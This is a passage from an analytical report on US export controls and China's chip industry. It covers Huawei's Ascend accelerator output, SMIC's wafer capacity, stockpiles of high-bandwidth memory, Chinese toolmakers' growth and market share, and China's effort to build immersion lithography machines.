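If Huawei sold 40 million phones a year (an assumed figure) with a 7nm processor the size of the Kirin 9030, they would use another 10,000 to 11,000 wafers a month, bringing the total for phones and accelerators to roughly 18,000 to 25,000. If China makes fewer than 20,000 a month, Huawei is already short of logic dies and there is nothing left for other designers. If SMIC can make 60,000, it has ample spare capacity, and something else must be limiting AI chip output. Yu's remarks fit the lower estimate better, or at least a figure well below 60,000.

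### The dies TSMC made

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 accelerators, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two logic dies each. If the rest were 910Bs, an older model with one logic die, and a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used about 1.8 million dies.

Huawei could have got all the dies for its 2025 accelerators from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. It shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would have left it with about 2.3 million TSMC dies for 2025. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so the exact split is unknown, but the American Enterprise Institute is probably right that most of the 2025 accelerators used TSMC dies.

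TSMC was barred in 2020 from making Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the ban in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company. The institute is therefore wrong to say that Huawei imported the wafers before US sanctions took effect.

Output in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how well the tool controls work. TSMC made its dies on tools that China can't buy, and Huawei got those dies because controls on finished chips failed. To make 1.8 million dies itself, SMIC would have needed 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month, which is a large share of China's output if Nikkei's sources are right.

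The TSMC dies also help explain why forecasts for 2025 were so far off. One reported estimate was 200,000 Ascend chips, about a quarter of the number Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues dismissed it at the time, but it may have been much closer to the number Huawei could have made without TSMC's dies.

The stock should have run out by about mid-2026, so this is the first year Ascend output depends mainly on SMIC. Even if Huawei shipped no more accelerators than in 2025, SMIC's production of Ascend dies would have grown a great deal.

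### What Huawei shipped in 2026

In 2025 Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each accelerator uses two dies, so that is enough for about 800,000 accelerators. The plan included 600,000 910Cs. At the yields above, SMIC would need 6,000 to 12,000 wafers a month to make the dies, so it could meet the target even on the low estimate of its capacity.

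Huawei's plans then grew. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 units of the 950PR, the first version of the new chip, with full shipments starting in the second half of the year. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal later reported a plan for 1.5 million accelerators across all models, or about 3 million dies.

Huawei hasn't published a count for 2026, but it has probably missed that figure. Xu said in October that 950PR volumes were still small and that the more powerful 950DT would ship in volume only at the end of the year or in early 2027. Huawei had also delivered more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many accelerators, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If these were all the 384-chip model, they contained about 384,000 910Cs, some delivered in 2025.

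Revenue gives another check. Huawei expected AI chip sales of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, Wu's summary of a Financial Times report. At the start of the year, a 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan ($8,900) and a 910C for about 90,000 yuan ($13,400), according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At those prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expected would bring in $12.5 billion. That already exceeds Huawei's forecast, without counting the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI also expected.

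Without the 950DTs, the total is about 1.2 million. If Huawei also ships only half of the 950PRs it planned, the total is about 800,000, the same as in 2025. The 2026 total will likely be between the two.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking DRAM dies and connecting the stack to the logic dies through thousands of tiny wires. Three companies dominate the market for advanced HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

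The US government restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and buyers rushed to beat the deadline, as they had with lithography machines. Patel and colleagues estimate that China collected 13 million stacks in all. Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. A 910C uses eight stacks, so those 7 million were enough for 875,000 accelerators, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

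Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates Huawei's output for the year from the memory available for each model.

| Model | Accelerators in 2026 (estimate) | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

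About two thirds of the accelerators with HBM would therefore depend on foreign stacks. The smuggling figures are very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. Huawei partly avoided this problem with the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and is designed to process users' prompts. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. Customers still need other accelerators to write the answer.

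The shortage has been more visible since the summer. In September Reuters reported that the quoted price of a 950DT had risen 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), and attributed the rise to the cost of HBM. Part of that cost comes from a worldwide shortage, which the controls did not cause. The price of the 950PR also rose about 30% during the year, though Epoch AI thinks that chip contains no HBM. Scarce logic dies or more expensive ordinary memory may therefore be partly responsible.

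The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers its next accelerator, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves (cited in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). The report relied heavily on anonymous dealers. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules. If the report is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs in early 2027.

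### How tool controls affect Chinese memory

CXMT isn't short of ordinary DRAM wafers. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at about 250,000 a month in 2025, but at the end of that year it used only about 5,000 a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM wafers to reach 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

To turn DRAM into HBM, a manufacturer has to etch deep holes through each die, fill them with copper, grind the wafer thin, and stack and bond the dies. The controls cover these steps unevenly. Epoch AI lists Lam Research's tools for etching the holes as controlled, but not Tokyo Electron's. It also lists the tools that fill the holes as controlled, while grinding tools face few restrictions. Some advanced bonding machines are restricted, but Patel and colleagues say CXMT can use older, slower ones without adding much to its costs.

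CXMT also prepared for a ban, buying years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List. In September 2025, it still hadn't installed the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines, and Patel and colleagues thought well-aimed controls could slow the conversion "massively".

The ban on selling HBM to China explains most of the current shortage. The tool controls affect how long CXMT takes to fill the gap, and they have probably delayed it less than they could have, because CXMT could stockpile tools and buy them from Japan.

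### China's share of AI computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's accelerators are also much more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The conversion compares how many calculations each chip can do per second on paper. Huawei's 950 counts as about 0.5 H100s and its 910C as about 0.8. Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

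The American Enterprise Institute's figure of 1–2% compares China with the whole US-led chip industry, which also makes accelerators for AMD, Google and others. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the other buyers get as much computing power from each stack as Nvidia does, the US-led total is about 44 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80%, so the Chinese total is about 1.1 million, or 2.5% of the US-led total.

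That uses the forecast of 1.5 million accelerators. Huawei more likely shipped 800,000 to 1.2 million, which would make China's share 1.5–2%. The institute's claim is therefore about right for 2026, even though some of the Chinese accelerators contain foreign memory.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could match about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2028. These estimates leave out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. If Huawei could ship all 750,000 of them, its output using only Chinese memory would rise to about 2% of Nvidia's in 2026. The lower figures are a fair guide to China's output of accelerators that can do every kind of AI work, but they don't cover everything China can make for itself.

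All these comparisons probably overstate Huawei's position in one respect, because its software is less mature and its customers get less out of each chip. But Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Is the gap closing?

*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues that the ban on EUV has held but that the United States is still losing ground, because Huawei is "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions". The best evidence for this argument is SMIC's progress. SMIC's dies have replaced most of the TSMC dies that Huawei relied on in 2025, and both SemiAnalysis and Nikkei's sources expect capacity to grow quickly. If China reached 100,000 wafers a month and used half of them for the 950, it could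 make at least 10 million accelerators a year, provided it had enough memory.

Huawei has also gained customers. Xu said that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. This reflects the restrictions on Nvidia more than Ascend's quality. 虎嗅网 notes that US-licensed sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Those sales were worth less than $0.9 billion, while Huawei's forecast implies about $3 billion a quarter.

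Epoch AI expects the gap with Nvidia to remain wide, mainly because Nvidia is improving faster. One of Nvidia's best accelerators is rated for about 7 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. Even in its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

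Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its earlier schedule, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Each generation is supposed to double performance, so a 970 should be four times as fast as a 950. But Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%. Unless Huawei's designs improve a lot, a 970 would need about 4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much logic silicon as a 950, and each wafer would provide only slightly more computing power.

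China's output is therefore likely to grow quickly while its share of the world's AI computing power stays in the low single digits until at least 2028. The growth matters more to Chinese AI companies than the share, because they need enough chips for their own work regardless of how far ahead Nvidia is.

Huawei's main constraint is also likely to shift from memory to logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei could narrow that lead by putting more logic silicon in each accelerator, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. The lack of EUV machines will therefore matter more as Chinese memory improves.

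## Chinese makers of etching, deposition and inspection tools

SMIC's multipatterning and CXMT's stacked memory both need large numbers of etching and deposition tools. Chinese companies have made much more progress with these tools than with lithography machines. In 2025 they supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the chipmaking tools sold in China, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Critics of the controls say the controls largely caused this growth, because fabs that fear losing foreign suppliers have a reason to buy Chinese tools. Defenders say China was building the industry anyway.

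### The main companies

Naura, a state-backed company founded in 2001, is the largest Chinese toolmaker. It makes etching and deposition tools. TrendForce (2026) reported in February that Naura's 28nm etching tools were in mass production. Naura also reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm lines (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, CSIS, 2026). China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. TechInsights ranks KLA fifth, so China Daily's ranking of Naura may be too high.

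AMEC, founded in 2004, specialises in plasma etching. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 process chambers (the sealed vessels in which a tool treats wafers) on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One of its 5nm etching tools has entered validation at TSMC, as TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports. A tool that passes this trial may still win few orders. AMEC has also moved into deposition. Its revenue from thin-film tools grew about fourteenfold in the first nine months of 2025 but made up only 5% of its sales, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Chip Tool Maker AMEC Thin-Film Revenue Soars Nearly 1,300% YoY* (2025).

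Sales at Piotech, which makes deposition tools, rose 82% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, the fastest growth of any big Chinese toolmaker, according to DIGITIMES's *Piotech leads growth as Chinese chip equipment makers post mixed 3Q25 results*.

ACM Research is based in California, but its main subsidiary is in Shanghai. About two thirds of its revenue comes from cleaning tools, and its managers are aiming for 60% of the Chinese market, according to VectorShift, which publishes records of earnings calls. It also makes plating tools, which deposit copper, including in the deep holes that connect stacked memory dies. ACM Research (2026) reported that its plating sales grew 168% in the second quarter of 2026.

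SiCarrier, a partner of Huawei, is the hardest of these companies to assess. Its quadruple-patterning patent attracted attention in 2024, but a patent doesn't show that a tool works in production. Like SiCarrier, Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries don't publish accounts, so most statistics on the industry leave them out.

The listed companies have grown quickly. In 2023 sales rose by about 50% at Naura and 32% at AMEC, according to Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. Naura, AMEC and ACM Research grew by as much as 45% in 2024, according to Wccftech's *US Considers Canceling Chinese Factory Chip Equipment Waivers*. AMEC's sales rose another 46% in the first nine months of 2025, to 8.06 billion yuan ($1.1 billion), and ACM Research's rose 36% in the second quarter of 2026. Naura's sales growth slowed to 25% in the first half of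 2026. Its profit grew less than its sales because it spent more on research and its gross margin fell, according to Li (2026) in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*.

Chinese toolmakers are still small next to their American competitors. Lam Research took in $5.1 billion in a single quarter of 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn* (2022). That is more than four times what AMEC took in over nine months of 2025.

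### Measuring the Chinese share

The localisation rate is the share of tools bought in China that Chinese companies made. Estimates for 2023 alone run from 9.6% to 47%.

| Who made the estimate | Localisation rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | 8% in 2021, 23.2% in 2025 | A market of $30.0 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025 |
| CSIS | 9.6% in 2023 | Value of tools bought by all customers operating in China |
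| Bernstein, in CSIS | 15% | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market |
| Reinsch and colleagues | 21% in 2022, 40% in 2023 | Share of tools produced domestically |
| Huatai Securities, in Reinsch and colleagues | 47% in January–August 2023 | Machines in tenders from Chinese foundries |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 | Share of tools used in China |
| Deloitte China | 35% in 2025 | A market of $55.9 billion |

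Yole Group's figures come from *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, which also forecasts 39% for 2030. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) reports Deloitte's figures, and TrendForce reports the industry association's.

The estimates differ partly because analysts count different things. Chinese tools make up a larger share of machines bought than of money spent, because the most expensive machines, especially lithography machines, are nearly all imported. A survey of tenders also misses purchases made in other ways, and figures for Chinese foundries leave out foreign-owned fabs in China, which have less reason to buy Chinese tools. The 40% figure for 2023 is particularly hard to accept because the industry's own association gives only 25% for 2024.

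Chinese toolmakers sold about $10.8 billion of tools at home in 2025 by Yole's figures, or 8% of the $136.2 billion that TechInsights counts worldwide, and $19.6 billion, or 14%, by Deloitte's. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that in 2024 Chinese companies had 7% of the world market for deposition tools, almost 9% for etching and cleaning, and hardly any for lithography. Those shares fit Yole's estimate much better than Deloitte's. However, CSET relies on revenue that companies report to TechInsights, and its data exclude tools that a company like Huawei makes only for itself.

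The industry association's 35% is also said to exceed an official target of 30% for 2025. The association may mean the 30% target in the government's 2015 roadmap, which is for tools that make chips at 20–14 nm. The 35% covers all tools, most of them for older nodes, so it doesn't show that China met that target.

### Why etching moved faster than inspection

Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* and CSET both break down their figures by type of tool. Yole estimates shares of the Chinese market, while CSET estimates shares of the world market and doesn't record where each sale took place.

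| Type of tool | Chinese share of the Chinese market, 2025 (Yole) | Chinese share of the world market, 2019–2024 (CSET) |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing and thinning | over 30% | up 8 percentage points (polishing only) |
| Etching and cleaning | over 30% | under 3% to almost 9% |
| Deposition | over 30% | 2% to 7% |
| Ion implantation | about 12% | no gain reported |
| Resist coating and developing | about 12% | no gain reported |
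| Inspection and measurement | about 12% | no gain reported |
| Lithography | under 5% | almost no change |

Technical difficulty explains much of this. Polishing tools are simpler than most others in a fab, and China's share of the world market for them rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Nearly all of that gain came from one company, Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines.

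Etching and deposition are harder, but other Chinese industries have some of the necessary skills. Naura also makes equipment for solar cells, which has a lot in common with chipmaking equipment. Fabs also need many etching and deposition tools for mature chips, so a newcomer can earn money from simple models while it develops better ones.

A fab can also try out an etching tool fairly safely. Engineers can use it on one undemanding step, measure the results with a trusted American inspection tool and go back to the old tool if the results are poor. A new inspection tool is riskier, because if it misses a defect, nobody may find out until the chips fail their final tests months later. KLA's machines have also been exposed to defects in the world's best fabs for decades, which a Chinese competitor can't easily match. The market for ion implantation tools is small, so a new supplier has fewer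 sales over which to spread development costs.

Market shares for broad categories of tools hide some Chinese weaknesses. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world market in 2024. ASM, the Dutch market leader, has more than half. In dry stripping, which removes used resist, China's 35% share of the world market comes mostly from Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

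Chinese tools are well established at 28 nm but not below it. American Affairs describes a plan for Chinese fabs and toolmakers to validate domestic equipment at 40 nm, then 28, 14 and eventually 7 nm. In February 2026 the industry was still working on a breakthrough at 14 nm, according to TrendForce. Some individual tools have reached more advanced nodes, but a fab needs a complete set. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that the gap still matters most in lithography, high-end measurement and the most advanced nodes.

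### Foreign parts in Chinese tools

Localisation rates count a tool as Chinese even if its pumps, valves or power supplies come from abroad, so they overstate how well China could cope with a complete cut-off. *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, published by index.vn, cites industry sources who say that almost every type of tool and component now has a Chinese version, but that these versions are less durable and reliable. When a part fails, the whole tool stops, which can cost a fab far more than the part itself.

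ACM Research has already run short of parts. In late 2025 its managers expected shipments to fall for the year, partly because of the shortage, according to VectorShift. They also blamed customers postponing deliveries and an unusually strong 2024, so it is unclear how much of the expected decline was due to the shortage. Since 2022 Chinese toolmakers have also lost much of the help they used to get from American engineers.

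### Targets and public money

The Chinese government set targets for domestic tools long before 2022. A national science plan made self-sufficiency in chip technology a goal in 2006, and a 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020.

Recent targets are more demanding and less formal. Reinsch and colleagues cite an "unwritten rule" that Chinese fabs should buy 70% of their tools at home. Companies also told them that officials make some fabs buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of Chinese suppliers, even when the tools lower yield. Since then, Beijing has reportedly begun to approve expansions only if fabs buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). TrendForce reports another target of 70% for mature nodes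 by 2027.

By value, half is a very high target. ASML's sales to China in 2025, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) puts at $8.1 billion, equal about a sixth of the whole Chinese market on Yole's figures. If a new fab spends a sixth of its budget on ASML machines, Chinese companies have to supply 60% of everything else for it to reach half:

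0.50 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.60.

Even in their best categories, Chinese toolmakers' market share is little more than half of what the rule requires. Officials must therefore be granting exceptions, measuring the share by number of machines instead of money spent, or applying the rule mainly to fabs that make mature chips.

Public money supports these targets. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and the Big Fund, the government's main chip investment fund, had invested in AMEC by 2015. The fund's third phase is worth $47.5 billion. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion for all public spending on the Chinese chip industry since 2014, though only part of that went to toolmakers.

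### Did the controls create the industry or speed it up?

Reinsch and colleagues argue that the controls "turbocharged" China's effort to remove American tools from its fabs. They base this on the localisation rates and tender counts above, company revenues and industry interviews. Revenue at China's ten largest toolmakers grew by 39% in the first half of 2023. According to a forecast reported in August 2023, AMEC's share of the market for one kind of etching tool would rise from 24% in October 2022 to 60%, as Lam Research's sales fell. American toolmakers told the researchers that their sales in China would have grown much faster if customers had not been looking for alternatives.

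Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Its interviewees stood to gain from looser controls, and its 40% figure for the localisation rate is probably much too high. But the interviews are still useful because toolmakers know which bids they lose and why, and there are no public statistics on this.

Gregory Allen disagrees in the CSIS study *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which the RAND Corporation funded. He points to the plans and subsidies from before 2022 and adds data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. That spending had grown extremely fast since 2015, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, we would expect growth to have sped up. AMEC's sales fit the same pattern, growing by more than 35% a year on average since 2012 but by 32% in 2023, the first full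 year of the new rules.

Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American export controls, and that it has done very well in electric cars. Bernstein found in 2024 that China was ahead of its 2015 targets for designing and making chips but might miss its targets for chipmaking tools. How hard a product is to make seems to predict China's progress better than whether the United States restricts it.

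A weakness of Allen's data, which he partly acknowledges, is that controls began before 2022. In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. Restrictions on Huawei and SMIC followed. Some of the growth before 2022, including growth from YMTC's campaign to replace American suppliers, was therefore a response to controls. Allen suggests that these early controls gave China a reason to build its own tools while leaving it free to buy American parts and advice, and that the 2022 rules took much of that help away. This would explain why growth slowed, but so would the rush to stockpile foreign tools.

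According to Shivakumar and colleagues, fabs resisted years of government pressure to buy Chinese tools because foreign ones were better, and the Chinese share stayed at around 10–15%. It rose to 25–35% in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to fabs' fear of losing access to foreign tools, together with government mandates.

The best argument that the controls mattered is that they made Chinese fabs more willing to work with domestic toolmakers. Subsidies can pay for a prototype, but a toolmaker also needs a fab that will run the machine every day, report its faults and accept lost wafers while engineers fix them. Allen is right that wanting a domestic industry isn't the same as being able to build one, but the two are connected for toolmakers, because they learn from customers who want their machines.

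Allen also compares chipmaking tools to nuclear submarines. If the United States sold submarines to China, he argues, nobody would expect China to stop building its own, and its engineers would learn a lot from taking the American ones apart. He concludes that selling China chipmaking tools won't stop it from developing its own either. But unlike a navy, which buys what its government tells it to, a fab loses money if its tools perform badly, so it has a reason to buy foreign tools if they work better.

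A rough calculation suggests how much the 2022 controls added. On Yole's figures, Chinese toolmakers' home sales grew from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $10.8 billion in 2025, or about 46% a year. If they had instead grown at 35% a year, AMEC's approximate long-run average, they would have reached

$2.4 billion × 1.35⁴ ≈ $8.0 billion,

or 17% of the 2025 market instead of 23%. The controls and the mandates that followed would then account for about 6 of the 15 percentage points gained since 2021. One company's growth is a crude baseline, and AMEC's average includes years after 2022. If the rest of the industry would have grown more slowly than AMEC, the controls explain more of the gain.

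The controls therefore probably led Chinese fabs to replace foreign tools a year or two sooner, mostly in etching, deposition and polishing at mature nodes, where they could still buy many of the foreign tools they replaced. Fabs have a stronger reason to switch where the controls are strictest, as in atomic layer deposition and the best inspection tools, but Chinese tools of those kinds are not good enough.

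### Foreign toolmakers' sales and research

American toolmakers expected the 2022 rule to reduce their revenue. Lam Research forecast a loss of $2–2.5 billion a year, and Applied Materials said the rule could cost it up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, a tenth of its sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials*. The company hoped to reduce the loss to $1.5–2 billion, partly by obtaining licences.

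Foreign toolmakers' sales in China boomed, as orders for unrestricted tools more than made up for lost sales of restricted ones. Allen finds that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing equipment, also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

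On Yole's figures, however, foreign suppliers lost market share in China even though their sales there rose 30%, from $27.6 billion in 2021 to $35.9 billion in 2025, because Chinese suppliers' sales more than quadrupled. Foreign toolmakers also came to depend more on customers whom Beijing can direct. The House Select Committee found that, at each of the five largest, the share of worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

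The boom has since faded for some foreign toolmakers. China provided 28% of Applied Materials' revenue from tools and services in its 2025 financial year but only 25% in the last quarter. According to TrendForce, the company warned that broader American rules could cost it $600 million in 2026. For the industry, demand elsewhere has more than made up for the decline. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, reported that world sales of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier. ASM's revenue rose 44% to a record that quarter, which the company attributed mainly to demand for AI chips (ASM, 2026). Both figures are well above Naura's 25% growth in the first half of the year, so Chinese toolmakers may no longer be gaining on their foreign rivals worldwide.

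There is little sign that lost sales have reduced research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compared 30 large chip and equipment companies over the two years before and after the October 2022 rule. Affected companies raised their research spending by 68%, against 27% for the others. The controls didn't cause that difference; affected companies tend to sell products for advanced AI chips, and that market was booming. The comparison can't show how much they would have spent without the controls, but it rules out a collapse in their research spending.

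### What the econometric studies found

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's research centre tried to separate the effect of the controls from everything else that was happening to trade. For *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), they collected monthly exports of 32 chip-related product types from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They then used a method called triple differences:

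effect = (change in controlled products sold to China − change in other products sold to China) − (the same difference for sales to other countries).

The first bracket removes changes in Chinese demand that affect all products, and the second removes changes in the worldwide market for the controlled products. The remainder should be the effect of the controls, provided nothing else changed China's demand for those products in particular at the same time.

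Bonnet and colleagues found no significant effect on American exports of chipmaking tools. Tool exports to China from the other economies in the study rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell by 38%. When they also allowed for shifts in each country's demand for related products, the overall effect fell to about 37%.

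They interpret the increase as Chinese buyers turning to suppliers outside the United States, which surely explains some of it. Companies told Reinsch and colleagues that one Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its products as free of American rules. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, published before the 2022 rules, had warned that controls imposed by one country alone would have this effect.

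But the trade data can't show how much business American companies lost. Most of the EU's increase probably came from ASML, whose lithography machines have no American equivalent. Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, so some of Singapore's exports are American companies' sales. Stockpiling also distorts the data, because buyers rushed to get the tools they expected governments to restrict next. Japanese toolmakers sold much more to China, but so did other exporters, and Japan's share of China's tool imports stayed at about 30% in the four years to 2024, slightly below its longer average, according to TrendForce (2025).

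Economists at the New York Federal Reserve, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?*). The companies stopped selling to those customers, struggled to find new ones and lost a combined $130 billion in market value. Reinsch and colleagues, citing an April 2024 version of the paper, report average falls of 2.5% in share price and 8.6% in revenue. Foreign companies with the same Chinese customers earned more. The study covers many industries and controls on named buyers, so we can't tell from its averages what happened to toolmakers, whose total sales to China kept rising.

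The effects on Chinese innovation are less certain. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a study that found Chinese companies produced more high-quality innovations in response to American controls between 2007 and 2019. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent filings in restricted fields of technology with those in other fields. American companies' filings in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields, and Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States. Neither study covers toolmakers separately. Patents would also be a weak measure of toolmakers' innovation, since companies keep secret much of the know-how that makes a tool reliable.

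## A Chinese immersion lithography machine

Fabs in China bought about 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024 because no Chinese company could supply one. Chinese engineers had been trying to build one for more than a decade. In July 2026 news organisations reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines.

### SMEE's long programme

For most of that time, China's main lithography company was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which has heavy state backing. By 2011 it had a prototype dry machine, the SSA600/10, that used 193 nm light. *New 0.75 NA ArF scanning lithographic tool* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) gives the machine's numerical aperture as 0.75, which at a k1 of 0.28 means a half-pitch of about 72 nm. Ten years later the 600 series was still SMEE's most advanced line and could make chips at 90 nm, according to EqualOcean's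 *Deep Dive*. The series remains the best SMEE ships, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

SMEE announced a 28nm immersion machine, the SSA/800, in 2023. State media reported its success and soon deleted the claim. Tom's Hardware says no fab has deployed it. But Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, thinks SMIC and some research institutes may have received working examples. SMEE dropped its plan to go public in October 2024, and in February 2025 it spun off part of its business as AMIES. TrendForce reported after the split that SMEE was still developing the immersion machine.

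SMEE has done better with simpler machines. AMIES says customers have installed 500 of its steppers, basic lithography machines used mostly for packaging chips, and Raaijmakers has heard from people in the industry that these are at least as reliable as the market leader's. But a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 shows how much its machines for making chips still have to improve. The contract is for a machine that uses 248 nm light, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. Coarse layers can tolerate that overlay, but it is more than six times the 2.40 nm at which Dutch controls on immersion machines begin.

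### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

The immersion machine that SMIC began testing in 2025 came from a different company, Shanghai Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The Financial Times reported the test that September and compared the machine, codenamed Mount Everest, with ASML's NXT:1950i from 2008. SMIC hoped to bring it into production lines from 2027. Tom's Hardware cites unconfirmed reports that Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025.

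On 27 July 2026 The Information, an American technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, and the first ones would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), and it has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

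All of this comes from anonymous sources, two for the production plan and one for the company's name. Company records give some support, as they list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address. Aishengna has no website, and nobody has shown the machine in public.

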